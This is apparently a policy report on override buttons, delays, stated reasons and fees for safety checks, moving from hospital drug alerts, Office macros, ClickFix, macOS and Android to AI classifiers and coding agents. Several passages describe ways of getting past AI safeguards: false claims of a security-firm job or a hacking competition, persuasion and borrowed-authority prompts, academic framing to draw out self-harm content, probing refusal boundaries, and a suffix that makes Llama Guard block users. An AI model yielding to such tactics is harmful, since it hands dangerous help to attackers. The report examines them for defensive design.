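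Unlike the warfarin hard stop, this one let doctors proceed by ordering a blood test, which the patient needed anyway. In the warfarin trial, the software couldn't determine whether a patient needed both drugs, and the doctor had to persuade somebody else before treatment could start. Hard stops that require a missing step seem safer than those that forbid a treatment, at least when the step is quick.

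### Do alerts help patients at all?

The newest reviews are fairly positive about alerts in general, though their evidence is poor. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell et al., 2025) reviewed 69 studies, of which 58 (84.1%) reported better prescribing. Only 8 of the 13 randomised trials reported this benefit, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies. Most studies failed most of the reviewers' quality tests, and researchers may have left disappointing results unpublished.

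Only 11 of the 69 studies reported patient outcomes, and seven of these found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. In another of the 11, an alert meant to shorten antibiotic courses after heart surgery was followed by a rise in surgical wound infections, though the researchers considered the rate acceptable.

Results also differed by type of alert. Prescribing improved in all four studies of allergy alerts and in nine of the eleven studies of alerts linking drugs to laboratory results, but in only five of the ten studies of drug interaction alerts. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes*, a review of research through 2024, calls the effect of interaction checks on patients "unproven". Hospitals should therefore be cautious about turning interaction alerts into hard stops in bulk, even though the best-known trial of a hard stop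 involved an interaction alert.

The *Making Healthcare Safer IV* review finds moderate evidence that medication alerts reduce prescribing and other medication errors, and low-strength evidence that they reduce injuries. For improved or better-targeted systems, it finds moderate evidence that they reduce both. The review could not estimate the net benefit because the studies that measured benefits generally didn't measure side effects such as wrong overrides.

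### Showing fewer alerts

Better targeting usually means showing fewer alerts. In a randomised trial in nine intensive care units, published in *The Lancet* in 2024, hospitals showed drug interaction alerts only for combinations that were high-risk in intensive care. AONL's *Tailored ICU alerts lead to decrease in high-risk DDIs* reports that patients received 12% fewer high-risk combinations. Bell and colleagues add that patients also spent less time in intensive care. Removing weak alerts apparently made clinicians more likely to act on the rest. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Best Practices for Reducing Unnecessary Medication Alerts* (2025) similarly recommends showing interaction alerts only for severe risks and tracking how often clinicians override them.

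The hospitals in that trial used a fixed list of dangerous combinations. Using the patient's record as well could remove many more false alarms. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* describes a 2021 comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that tailored alerts to each record was the better classifier, producing 93% fewer alerts and catching more of the real problems.

Several teams have used machine learning for this. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) reports results from Sheba Medical Center in Israel, where the MedAware system generated almost 100 times fewer alerts than the hospital's older rules. The alerts were five times more clinically relevant and led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The figure for prescribing changes is probably a rate per alert. If so, the system prompted fewer changes in total,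 and the comparison doesn't show whether the additional changes under the older rules mattered.

Other work is at an earlier stage and less convincing than the Lancet trial. VUMC's *AI aids efforts to cut nuisance alerts for health care teams* (2024) describes software at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that suggests refinements to alert rules, many of which matched changes that clinicians had made by hand. A multi-hospital study of its effects on patients was only being considered. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of machine-learning alerts with outpatients, but the trial had no comparison group. Single-site studies have so far shown only that it is feasible for software to learn how each prescriber responds to alerts and hide alerts accordingly.

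*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) warns that software trained on clinicians' responses to alerts may perpetuate their bad decisions. At the 793-bed hospital, for example, software that hid the kidney alerts clinicians overrode could have hidden warnings that they were nearly always wrong to dismiss. An AI company that retrained its classifier on users' overrides would take the same risk, and some of those overrides would come from malicious users.

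### What a hard stop needs

Hard stops seem to work best when they are rare and usually right, and when a clinician can quickly reach someone able to lift them. This conclusion combines findings from separate studies, since no trial has varied all three factors.

Suppose a hospital's clinicians enter 10,000 orders a day and 7% trigger an alert. If every alert were a hard stop that took a pharmacist five minutes to resolve, the hospital would need 58 hours of pharmacists' time a day. If 30% of the alerts were relevant, 490 of the 700 would be false alarms. Requests would soon back up, and patients would wait for drugs they needed. Pharmacists might also start approving requests without much thought, in which case their review would add delay but little protection. With 93% fewer alerts, pharmacists would have 49 to resolve a day, which would take about four hours.

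Speed matters most when the blocked treatment is urgent. In the Philadelphia trial, four patients waited for treatment even though someone could lift the block. The People's Pharmacy concludes that serious alerts should be used very sparingly and should put the prescriber in touch with the pharmacy immediately. A hospital could also have the software page the pharmacist automatically, so that a distracted doctor can't leave the order unresolved.

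A soft stop is also safer with clinicians than with most chatbot users. Clinicians have years of training, log in under their own names, and can lose their licences for reckless prescribing. Nearly all of them want the patient to recover, so m mostly measures honest mistakes. If they override an alert wrongly, the record shows who did it, their stated reason, and often what happened to the patient. Researchers could judge overrides in Boston only because they had those records. An AI company usually sees only the conversation, and can't find out whether the person who asked about sedation was a nurse or what they did with the answer.

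The third party, a hospital pharmacist, has similar advantages, because pharmacists know the drugs, can open the patient's record and can ring the ward. A hospital that gave its nurses an AI assistant could let a pharmacist on duty release a blocked answer about sedation in minutes. A member of the public who asks the same question at home has no such colleague, and a reviewer at the AI company would have little evidence beyond the user's word.

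## How an override can be abused

Hospitals can let doctors dismiss most alerts because nearly all doctors want the patient to recover. A company that offers an override to the public can't assume its users mean well, and a criminal may talk even well-meaning users into overriding a block.

### Four routes

An override can lead to deliberate harm in four ways:

- A malicious user presses the button. The poisoner asks about sedatives, sees "continue anyway" and clicks it, without having to tell a single lie.
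- A malicious user states a false purpose or profession. If the override asks for a reason, the poisoner claims to work in intensive care.
- An honest user is talked into pressing it. A caller who claims to be from the IT department might tell an employee to approve a command that the company's software has just stopped.
- An attacker steals an account and inherits its override rights. If a hospital's account can get answers about sedation, so can anybody who signs in with a stolen password.

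A defence against one kind of abuse may be useless against another.

| Who overrides | Would a clearer warning help? | Would an identity check help? |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious user who just clicks | No | Yes, by deterring people who don't want to be traceable |
| Malicious user with a false story | No | Yes, if somebody checks the story too |
| Honest user deceived by a criminal | Sometimes | No, because the user really is who they claim to be |
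| Attacker in a stolen account | No | Only if the check happens again at the time of the override |

Deceived users are a problem for the idea that people should override the classifier when they know something it doesn't. They may believe, for example, that a file came from a colleague when a criminal made that up.

An attacker can also take over an account by deceiving its user. Some services let people sign in on one device by typing a short code on another. In device code phishing, a criminal persuades the victim to enter a code that signs the criminal in. Microsoft (2025) found in its *Digital Defense Report* that 93% of the device code phishing cases it saw in twelve months came in the second half. For the following year, Microsoft (2026) reports that abuse of identities and credentials made up 10% of the attack activity it observed against AI systems on its Azure cloud, compared with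 16% for jailbreaks. Neither figure measures how often the attackers used override rights.

An attacker may also exploit an override that stays in force. Microsoft's email customers can set overrides that let mail from chosen senders past the filters. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that, between July and September, malicious messages forging the addresses of familiar business services exposed the risks of security overrides. An attacker who can forge an address covered by an override may get mail past the filters without persuading anyone to click anything.

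### Microsoft removes a button

The best-documented attempt to stop this kind of abuse concerns macros, small programs inside Office documents that automate tasks such as filling in a spreadsheet. Criminals emailed people documents containing malicious macros. Office showed a warning bar, but one click on the bar's "Enable content" button ran the macro. The criminals' messages typically claimed that the document was important and that the reader had to enable macros to view it. An older Microsoft post, *Macro-based malware infection is still increasing*, reported that 98% of Office-targeted threats used macros.

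In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet by default. Microsoft explained, in a statement quoted by the technology news site Thurrott, that "users could still decide to enable the macros by clicking a button" and that criminals took advantage of this. Most of the people who clicked were honest users who had been deceived.

Microsoft's *Macros from the internet are blocked by default in Office* describes the new block. Windows attaches a label, the Mark of the Web, to files from the internet. When someone opens a labelled document containing macros, Office shows a banner with a "Learn More" button and no "Enable content" button. The user can still lift the block by ticking a box in the file's properties, unless an employer's policy prevents it. For most people it is therefore still a soft block, but the override is much less obvious. A victim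 now has to leave the document and follow several steps, which gives them more time to become suspicious.

Microsoft also tried to spare legitimate work. The block doesn't apply to files in folders that the user or employer has marked as trusted, macros signed by a trusted publisher, or documents whose macros the user had already enabled. Microsoft began the rollout in a preview version in April 2022 and later extended it, but withdrew the change in July because users still complained. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft Office will block macros from the web by default*, the rollout resumed on 27 July. Some business customers on slower update schedules didn't get the block until January 2023.

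### What the attackers did

In October 2021, Microsoft announced a similar block for an older type of Excel macro. Proofpoint, a company that filters email for businesses, reports in *How Threat Actors Are Adapting to a Post-Macro World* that attackers' use of macro-enabled attachments fell by about 66% between then and June 2022. Computer Weekly reports that campaigns using VBA macros, the main type, fell from just under 70 in October to just over 21 in June.

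Over the same months, campaigns using container files or Windows shortcuts rose by nearly 175%. A container file, such as a ZIP archive, holds other files. Windows labelled the container as coming from the internet, but the document inside could lose the label, in which case Office treated it as a local file and offered the old button again. Other containers held a malicious program, so the criminals didn't need a macro. Campaigns with shortcut files rose by 1,675%, and at least ten of the groups that Proofpoint tracks had started using them since February.

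Proofpoint's measurements end a month before Microsoft resumed the rollout for good. Much of the shift therefore happened before most users had the new block, apparently because attackers read the announcements and prepared. A company that compares abuse in the month before and the month after it removes an override could miss most of the effect.

The series also has no comparison group, and a single gang can move the totals. Use of the older Excel macros jumped in March 2022, probably because the group behind the Emotet malware ran more campaigns, and Emotet activity fell again in April. But IBM also saw a decline in later data, with 93% less spam carrying documents with VBA macros in 2023 than a year earlier, and almost none after late March.

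### How much harm moved elsewhere

The macro block was very successful at stopping criminals from abusing macros. It is much less clear whether the block reduced the total number of victims, because Proofpoint and IBM counted campaigns and emails rather than infected computers.

Subtracting the rise in other methods from the fall in macros doesn't give the net change, because the percentages have different starting points. A rise of 1,675% could mean going from 4 campaigns to 71 or from 40 to 710. The new methods did reach victims. The Center for Internet Security's *Cyber Threat Actors Evading MOTW for Malware Delivery* reports that incident response cases and malware submissions involving container files rose by 173% from 2021 to 2022.

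There is some evidence that the change made crime harder. In a 2023 report, Proofpoint described attackers trying one file type and technique after another without settling on a reliable replacement. Some of the better-equipped groups developed new methods, and others copied them weeks or months later. Before the block, any criminal could use the same macro trick for years. Repeatedly inventing new tricks takes time and money, and presumably some criminals gave up or infected fewer people.

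By late 2024, attackers were having great success with ClickFix attacks, in which a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. The page tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying a command and pasting it into a part of the operating system that runs commands, which installs malware. Many security tools treat the command as legitimate because the user runs it. The attack doesn't require an "Enable content" button because people can already run whatever they like on their own computers.

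In Microsoft's 2025 *Digital Defense Report*, ClickFix accounted for 47% of the initial break-ins in notifications from the company's Defender Experts service, ahead of phishing at 35%. The security company ESET (2026) detected more than twice as much of it in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and found that the fake pages had spread to AI-themed help. Palmer (2026), in *ClickFix Now Cybercriminals' Favorite Malware Delivery Technique*, reports that it was the leading way of delivering malware in attacks that the security company ReliaQuest examined from March to May 2026. On 30 October, Netskope's *ClickFix* still ranked it first worldwide, although it had fallen by 31% from the previous four weeks.

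Palmer (2026), however, reports in *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* that phishing was the dominant way in among incidents that Cisco's Talos team was called to investigate. The two categories overlap, since a phishing email can lead to a ClickFix page. Each company also sees only its own customers, so the 47% shouldn't be taken as ClickFix's share of all cyberattacks. Still, Microsoft (2026) again lists people as a heavily exploited way in.

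We can't conclude that the macro block caused the rise of ClickFix, because more than two years separate them and criminals might have adopted such an effective trick anyway. At most, the evidence suggests that removing the button nearly ended one form of abuse and probably made attacks harder for a while, but attackers could still deceive people with other tricks. Criminals had many other ways to run a program on Windows, whereas someone seeking rare expertise from an AI model may have few alternatives.

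### Apple keeps the button for doubtful cases

Apple's response to ClickFix is a useful example of displacement because attackers reacted within weeks. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Apple added a warning that appears when someone pastes a possibly harmful command into Terminal, the Mac program for typing commands. The warning explains that scammers often encourage people to do this, and it has a "Paste Anyway" button. Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script* tells users to click the button only if they are certain that the command comes from a trusted source.

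Apple treats known malware differently. 钟 (2026) reports in *macOS 26.4 为何拦截部分终端命令*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, that the malware alerts offer no way to continue, and that the softer warning is aimed at people who don't often use Terminal and have copied a command from a website, chatbot, message or email. This division makes sense because almost nobody has a good reason to run known malware on their own computer, so a hard block rarely gets in honest users' way. A merely suspicious command is more often harmless, and programmers who paste commands all day would soon stop reading the warnings.

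The protection has stopped at least one real attack. *ClickFix-Angriff über Reddit* (Chris, 2026) describes a fake HBO Max advertisement on Reddit that led Mac users to a malicious page in September, where Apple's software blocked the command. But ReliaQuest had already seen attackers avoid Terminal by sending people to Script Editor, another Apple program that can run commands. Similarly, *Don’t Listen to Anyone Who Tells You to Drag a Text File* (Monge IT Consulting, 2024) reports that after Apple made it harder to open unapproved apps, criminals began telling victims in 2024 to drag a file into Terminal instead.

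"Paste Anyway" has the same weakness as "Enable content". A criminal who can persuade people to open an unfamiliar program and paste a command can probably persuade some of them to click one more button. Apple's warning at least describes the scam while it is happening, which gives the victim a specific reason to doubt the instructions. A general statement that a command "may be unsafe" would be easier for a criminal to explain away.

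AI companies should expect the same trick. A web page could tell someone to give a coding agent a particular instruction and approve whatever it proposes. (Malicious text can also hijack an agent directly, with no need to persuade the user.)

### Claimed jobs and purposes

Chatbot users can often get a stricter or looser answer without an override button, because the model may respond to what they say about themselves. Attackers have exploited this. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code in attacks on about thirty organisations, after telling the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests. The same month, Google described an attacker who got a refusal from Gemini, claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, and then received help.

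Experiments also find that unverified claims can make a model much more likely to comply. In *Call Me A Jerk* (2025), Meincke and colleagues ran 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, asking it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Standard persuasion techniques raised compliance from 33% to 72% on average. One technique was to say that a famous AI developer had promised that the model would help. The model then complied with the drug request about 95% of the time, compared with about 5% when the promise was attributed to someone who knew nothing about AI. The model had no way to check either claim. This technique relies on borrowed authority rather than a claim about the user's own job, and newer models may be harder to fool.

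*For Argument's Sake, Show Me How to Harm Myself!* (Schoene and Canca, 2025) found that chatbots could be led to give harmful information about suicide and self-harm when users described their questions as academic or hypothetical. The person giving the false purpose may be the one in danger, so the problem isn't confined to malicious users.

Models may also react to personal details that have nothing to do with the request. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, gave GPT-3.5 invented user biographies and found that it refused requests for censored or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian-American. A model that changes its answer because a user states a profession may not be reasoning about whether people in that profession would need it.

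An AI system should still consider what users say about themselves, because a good answer for a nurse differs from a good answer for a member of the public. A claim to be a nurse is also some evidence at first. If 90% of nurses mention their job and 30% of poisoners pretend to have it, the claim is three times as common among nurses. Once poisoners learn that the claim works, they will all make it, and it will no longer distinguish them from nurses. Unverified claims are therefore most useful where a wrong answer does limited harm. For more dangerous requests, somebody has to check the claim.

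### Showing attackers where the line is

A visible override can help attackers even if they never use it. Attackers who see that a request is blocked but can be overridden learn that the classifier flagged it and that the company doesn't consider it one of the worst cases. They could send many slightly different requests to find where requests change from allowed to overridable to forbidden, then stay just inside the limit.

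Software companies face a similar problem when they fix security flaws. The Microsoft summary of 2026 notes that "a patch is also a disclosure", because attackers can study a fix to find the weakness it closes. Companies still publish patches, since leaving the flaw open would be worse.

One reason to make blocks visible is that honest users can't contest hidden ones. An ordinary refusal already reveals most of what an attacker wants to know, so the override reveals only a little more. A company can limit abuse by naming the general category of the problem without revealing the score or the words that raised it, and by looking more closely at accounts that trigger many flags in a row. But vague messages also make it harder for honest users to see what went wrong.

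### Blocking honest users on purpose

Besides trying to get past the classifier, an attacker can make it block people who have done nothing wrong. Security researchers call an attack that stops people from using a service a denial of service.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested an attack that makes Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's classifier, block users' requests. In their scenario, an attacker tampers with the software on a user's computer so that it adds about 30 characters of text to every request. The text looks harmless and doesn't appear on the user's screen. The researchers used an automated search to find text that would trigger the classifier, and the best examples caused it to block more than 97% of users' requests.

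The attacker first needs access to the user's software, and someone with that access could often do worse things. The attack is easier where a classifier also checks web pages, because a stranger could plant text in a page to stop AI assistants from summarising it. A hostile customer could also send forbidden requests through a business's chatbot, hoping the AI company will suspend the whole business. Attaching a user identifier to each request reduces that danger.

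A hard block with no appeal makes these attacks more damaging. The victim gets repeated refusals, can't tell why, and may lose the account. An override would let them keep working, and the sudden rise in overrides could alert the company to the attack.

A plain override button is a bad remedy if an attacker controls how often it appears. If nearly every request triggered a warning, users would quickly stop paying attention, and the attacker could then slip in a request that deserves a warning. Criminals already use a related trick called email bombing, signing a victim up for thousands of newsletters. Microsoft's 2025 report describes how the flood of email can hide real security alerts or confuse the victim, who then gets a call from someone posing as IT support and offering to help.

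It would be safer to show the user which part of the input caused the flag and let them remove it. The victim of a planted document could leave it out, and the victim of tampered software would see text they had never typed. But showing the flagged text would also reveal the trigger to people who are testing the limits. For most categories, the company could reveal the source, such as a file or web page, without revealing the exact words. When accounts are at stake, the victim also needs a person who can review the evidence and restore access.

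## Delays, reasons and fees as friction on an override

A company that worries about abuse can keep an override but make it slower, more laborious or more expensive to use. This friction can make honest users think again and catch mistakes, such as a command that would delete the wrong folder. It can also burden harmful users more than harmless ones, so that more of the harmful ones give up.

Friction helps much less if it deters harmless and malicious users equally. In the worked example where each harmful request is as bad as 20 wrongly blocked requests, an override does more good than harm only if harmless users complete it at least 3.8 times as often as malicious users do (the ratio a/m). The table below starts with a plain button that 80% of each group presses, then adds three invented kinds of friction. The net figures leave out the burden of the friction itself.

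| Friction | a | m | a/m | Net effect of the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | −11,204 |
| Deters half of each group | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | −5,602 |
| Deters half of harmless users and an eighth of malicious ones | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.57 | −11,302 |
| Deters a fifth of harmless users and four fifths of malicious ones | 0.64 | 0.16 | 4 | +157 |

Deterring half of each group halves the loss, but removing the button would eliminate it. Friction that mostly deters harmless users leaves the company slightly worse off than a plain button would. Even the friction in the last row produces only a small gain. That gain would disappear if the friction caused each harmless user who overrides a loss one-twentieth as large as the loss from a wrong block.

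### Ordeals

Economists have studied friction as a way to sort applicants for government aid. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, use the term "ordeal" for a burden with no direct benefit that applicants must bear to qualify, such as tedious paperwork. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of wellbeing from the aid and another would gain 10. If applying lowers each person's wellbeing by 11 units, only the first will apply, and the government doesn't have to find out who needs the money more.

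Ordeals are better at sorting applicants when they are less of a burden to the people who most need the benefit. Nichols and Zeckhauser give the example of a health programme that pays for treatment only in hospital. Most very ill people would want to be in hospital anyway, so the rule is little burden to them. But it was hard on one girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, and President Reagan had the requirement waived for her.

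The argument mostly fails for overrides, because an ordeal selects the people who want something most. In a welfare programme, those are usually the people the government hopes to help. But if a curious student values a blocked answer at 10 and a poisoner values it at 100, an 11-unit ordeal deters the student but not the poisoner. A nurse might also value the answer at 100, in which case the ordeal can't separate the nurse from the poisoner. Nichols and Zeckhauser themselves say that a restriction must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients.

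Making an ordeal harsher may not make it better at sorting people. Purnamasari, Wai-Poi and their co-authors ran a field experiment on aid for poor households in Indonesia. Requiring people to apply in person improved targeting, but moving the test centre farther away reduced applications without improving targeting further.

Ordeals can still deter people with casual bad intentions, such as someone who types a nasty request for a laugh. They can also work against attackers who need many attempts, if an honest user goes through the ordeal once and an attacker has to repeat it thousands of times.

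### Forcing people to look

Some friction raises a/m by making people read the part of a warning that matters. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) paid people recruited online to review three games websites. The researchers secretly ran the third site, which showed a fake Windows box asking for permission to install Microsoft's Silverlight software. Some participants saw "Microsoft" as the publisher, and others saw "Miicr0s0ft", a clue that the software might be malicious.

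With an ordinary dialog box, 63% of participants installed the software from Microsoft and 61% installed the software from "Miicr0s0ft", so the misspelled name made almost no difference. In another version, moving the mouse to the install button set off a yellow highlight that spread to the publisher's name, and the button didn't work for five seconds. With that version, 31% installed the suspicious software and 60% installed the Microsoft software. The ratio of the Microsoft installation rate to the suspicious one rose from 1.04 to 1.9. The same highlight without the delay produced a ratio of about 1.6, which suggests that much of the benefit came from drawing attention to the publisher's name.

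A longer delay added little benefit. In a second experiment, the box requested permission to use files on the participant's computer. Doubling the delay to ten seconds cut approvals of the harmless request about as much as approvals of the suspicious one, though each group had fewer than 40 people.

Delays were more useful once people had grown used to the box. In a third experiment, participants repeatedly dismissed the same box until its text changed to tell them to press a different button. When they could dismiss the box without delay, at most 20% noticed the change immediately, even with the text in bright yellow on black. That share rose to 59% with the moving highlight and delay, and to about three quarters when participants had to retype the text each time. *Harder to Ignore?*, by Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, later found that only the two designs that made people interact with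 the text itself worked as well after many repetitions as after a few.

People sometimes read a warning and ignore it. Of the 96 people who had to retype "Miicr0s0ft" to install the suspicious software, 31 installed it, and 23 of those could name the publisher afterwards. In pilot tests, people who had spotted the misspelling often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

As with browser warnings, none of this would deter someone who means harm. For example, having to retype a question about poison would not stop a poisoner, who already understands what they are asking.

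### Pages that interrupt

A warning page that interrupts people can change their behaviour even if they don't understand it. Kaiser, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation*, asked 40 students to look up facts on Google. The students clicked a search result 33 times out of 40 when a label beside it warned of disinformation, but continued 18 times out of 40 when a full-page warning interrupted them after the click.

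In a larger online experiment with 238 people, participants clicked through only 16% of interrupting pages. They looked at a second source in 86% of searches with a warning, compared with 19% of searches without one.

The wording of the warning page did not seem to matter. One version had a skull and said only that the website was dangerous, and hardly anyone realised that it was about false information. Liberal participants went to a second source 85% of the time after seeing that version and 87% of the time after seeing the clearest one. Kaiser and colleagues suspect that friction was responsible, since going back was easier than reading the page and deciding whether to believe it. They didn't test this directly, and they worry that platforms could steer readers this way without informing them.

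If they are right, a similar page would also turn people away from harmless sites, which would do little to improve a/m. The participants could easily turn back because other search results were one click away. Someone whose only source is the blocked answer would lose more by giving up and might be more determined to continue.

### Typed reasons and records

Workplace tools for preventing data leaks often let employees override a block if they give a reason. In Microsoft Purview, for example, an administrator can block emails that contain customers' card numbers but let the sender override the block by entering a business justification. The administrator can then review the override and the reason.

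Writing a reason such as "this is for our auditor" takes a few seconds and may lead the sender to notice that the address isn't the auditor's. A record of the reason can also deter employees who mean harm, because their employer knows who they are and can question them later. An anonymous chatbot user has much less to fear from a record. A caller who has talked an employee into sending the file can also tell the employee what reason to give.

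If nobody reads the reasons people give for an override, they learn to type anything that lets them proceed, much as some hospital doctors rushed through compulsory pain assessments. A list of ready-made reasons is quicker to use than a blank box, but it also makes it easier to give a meaningless answer, since a user can pick the top one without thinking.

The records still help show who is overriding. In the worked example where the override does more good than harm, users override 3,092 flags, 95 of them maliciously. Reviewers who read a tenth of these records at three minutes each would spend about 15 hours and find nine or ten malicious overrides, if they recognised them all. That is too few to measure m precisely, but enough to show what the abuse looks like and which reasons malicious users give.

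### A one-day wait on Android

In 2026, Google introduced a much longer delay for sideloading, which means installing Android apps from outside the official store. Keverenge (2026), in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*, reports that Google's new requirement for app developers to prove their identity took effect on 30 September for participating app stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand.

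People who want an app from an unverified developer can use what Google calls the advanced flow. Forsythe (2026), in *Android developer verification*, who manages Android app safety at Google, describes these steps:

1. The user turns on developer mode in the phone's settings.
2. The user confirms that nobody is coaching them.
3. The user restarts the phone and unlocks it again.
4. The user waits one day.
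5. The user confirms the change with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and allows apps from unverified developers for seven days or indefinitely.

Even after that, each such app comes with a warning and an "Install Anyway" button.

The steps target scammers who stay on the phone and frighten people into installing malicious software, for example by threatening them with legal trouble or harm to a relative. Restarting the phone ends the call and cuts off any remote access. The one-day wait gives the victim time to calm down or speak to someone else. It hinders a scammer more than a hobbyist who wants an unusual app, because the scammer depends on panic, which may fade within a day, and the hobbyist can usually wait.

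The wait is weaker against patient criminals. Someone who has spent weeks posing as a romantic partner can call again the next day, and any scammer can tell the victim to deny being coached. A person who chooses "indefinitely" to install a harmless app no longer has the wait to protect them from later scams, only the "Install Anyway" warning. The seven-day option avoids this, but once it expires, the user must repeat the process to install a new app or an update.

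Google has tried to reduce the burden on frequent users. According to Android Authority's *Google just gave Android power users a huge sideloading win* (2026), the setting can carry over to a new phone, so people have to wait only once, and anyone who switches it off has ten minutes to switch it back on without another wait. While the setting is off, updates to apps from unregistered developers fail. The rules exempt ADB, a tool that programmers use to install apps from a computer.

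Many Android enthusiasts object. *Take a look* (Simons, 2026) describes frustration among the first people to get the new process, and a poll of Android Authority's readers that found widespread opposition. Those readers probably sideload more than most people. Users can opt out through the advanced flow, although the campaign Keep Android Open says there is "no opt-out". The campaign also argues that Google is taking control of software it doesn't distribute, and cites F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, which calls the change an "existential threat". Even if users have to wait only once, a developer who refuses to register could lose everyone who won't wait at all.

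Google replies that few apps are affected. It says registered apps account for over 99% of installs worldwide (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification.

There is still little evidence that the wait protects people. Google's *Android developer verification* cites an analysis that found over 90 times more malware from sideloaded sources than on Google Play. That is a good reason for caution with sideloaded apps, but it doesn't show how much of the malware reached people under pressure from a scammer, or how many of them would change their minds within a day. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google will nevertheless begin a global rollout of the scheme in January 2027, starting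 with seven app distributors and extending to all sources of apps over several months.

An AI company could use a similar wait when someone asks to switch off a protection altogether. The wait would work poorly for single requests, because a nurse who needs an answer about sedation can't wait until the next day.

### Charging for refused requests

Anthropic charges for some requests that its classifiers refuse. It says the purpose is to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, in which attackers may send huge numbers of requests to find one that gets through. The fee adds friction to trying, but it doesn't buy an override, because the model still won't answer.

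Anthropic charges for requests that a classifier stops before the model has written anything if they fall into one of three categories: biology, the development of frontier language models, and distillation, which here means trying to extract the model's internal reasoning. It chose these because they had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. A cybersecurity request blocked at the same point is free. If a classifier stops the answer partway through, the user pays for the input and the text written so far in every category.

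A falsely flagged user pays the same as an attacker. Suppose a biologist asks Opus 5.5 a harmless virology question, and the classifier flags it and sends it to Opus 5 before Opus 5.5 has written anything. The biologist pays for the refused request and then for the answer from Opus 5 at that model's rates. Anthropic gives a credit because Opus 5 has to process the earlier conversation from scratch, but its billing rules mention no refund for a false positive.

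A fee for each refusal costs attackers more than legitimate users when an attack takes many attempts. If a refusal cost one cent, a biologist with 20 false positives a year would pay 20 cents, and an attacker who tried 100,000 variations would pay $1,000. That might stop a bored teenager or make a small criminal group more selective, but it would hardly deter a government that wanted a weapon, and an attacker using a stolen account wouldn't pay the fee at all.

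Even with a low false positive rate, most of the people who pay could be legitimate users, because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones. Anthropic's ordinary charges also rise with the amount of text, so a scientist who attaches several long papers could pay far more per refusal than an attacker testing one-line questions.

Charging for mistakes also gives a company less reason to fix them. Anthropic limits this problem by leaving out the categories where it makes more mistakes. It could do better by making each account's first few refusals each month free, or by refunding users when a review finds the classifier was wrong. Either change would spare most honest users and keep the charge for people who send thousands of flagged requests.

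### Setting the level

How much friction makes sense depends on how often the warning appears, whether the user can undo the result, how urgent the task is, and whether somebody may be pressuring the user.

The more often a warning appears, the lighter the friction has to be. A five-second delay that appears 40 times a day adds up to more than three minutes, and people soon learn to wait it out without reading the warning. A one-day wait is tolerable if it happens once in several years. When a warning appears every hour, the company should reduce the false alarms before it adds any friction.

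When a mistake can be undone, an undo button is better than a delay because it doesn't slow down users who were right. Deleting the only copy of a folder or showing a dangerous answer deserves a delay, because neither can be undone.

Delays do more harm when a task is urgent. If a named employee has an urgent task, the company can allow the override immediately, record the reason and review the override the same day. This works only if the reviewer can still respond to a bad override, such as by disciplining the employee or correcting the mistake. If the possible harm is too serious to deal with afterward, somebody has to be on duty to decide quickly whether to allow the override.

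When someone is pressuring a user to override the classifier, the user needs time away from that person. A delay of a few seconds or a box asking for reasons won't help a scam victim who is still on the phone. The company can require a restart or a wait that outlasts the call, and describe the scam in the warning.

The following examples are illustrations rather than tested rules.

| Situation | Suitable friction |
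|---|---|
| Changing a file that has a backup, many times a day | None, but an easy undo |
| Deleting a folder that has no backup | Retyping the folder's name |
| An intensive-care nurse's urgent question, on a hospital account | A short reason, with a review the same day |
| Turning off scam protection | A restart and a one-day wait |
| Sending thousands of similar flagged requests | A fee after a free allowance |

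A company can test its choice by randomly assigning users to a lighter or heavier level of friction and reviewing a sample of the overrides from each group. The heavier level is worth keeping if the harmful overrides it prevents outweigh the harmless ones it prevents and the trouble it causes everyone else. If it reduces harmful and harmless overrides by the same proportion, the company should go back to the lighter level, or remove the override option if allowing overrides was already doing more harm than good.

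## Overruling the classifier that checks an AI agent's actions

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer, and it can propose hundreds of actions a day. Two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, can now send risky actions to a classifier instead of asking the user. The user then decides less often, mostly when the classifier blocks an action.

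### Why coding agents stopped asking about everything

Claude Code used to ask for permission before every file change and shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system). Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that users therefore couldn't start a large task and walk away. Users also stopped paying attention to the prompts. They accepted 93% of them, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

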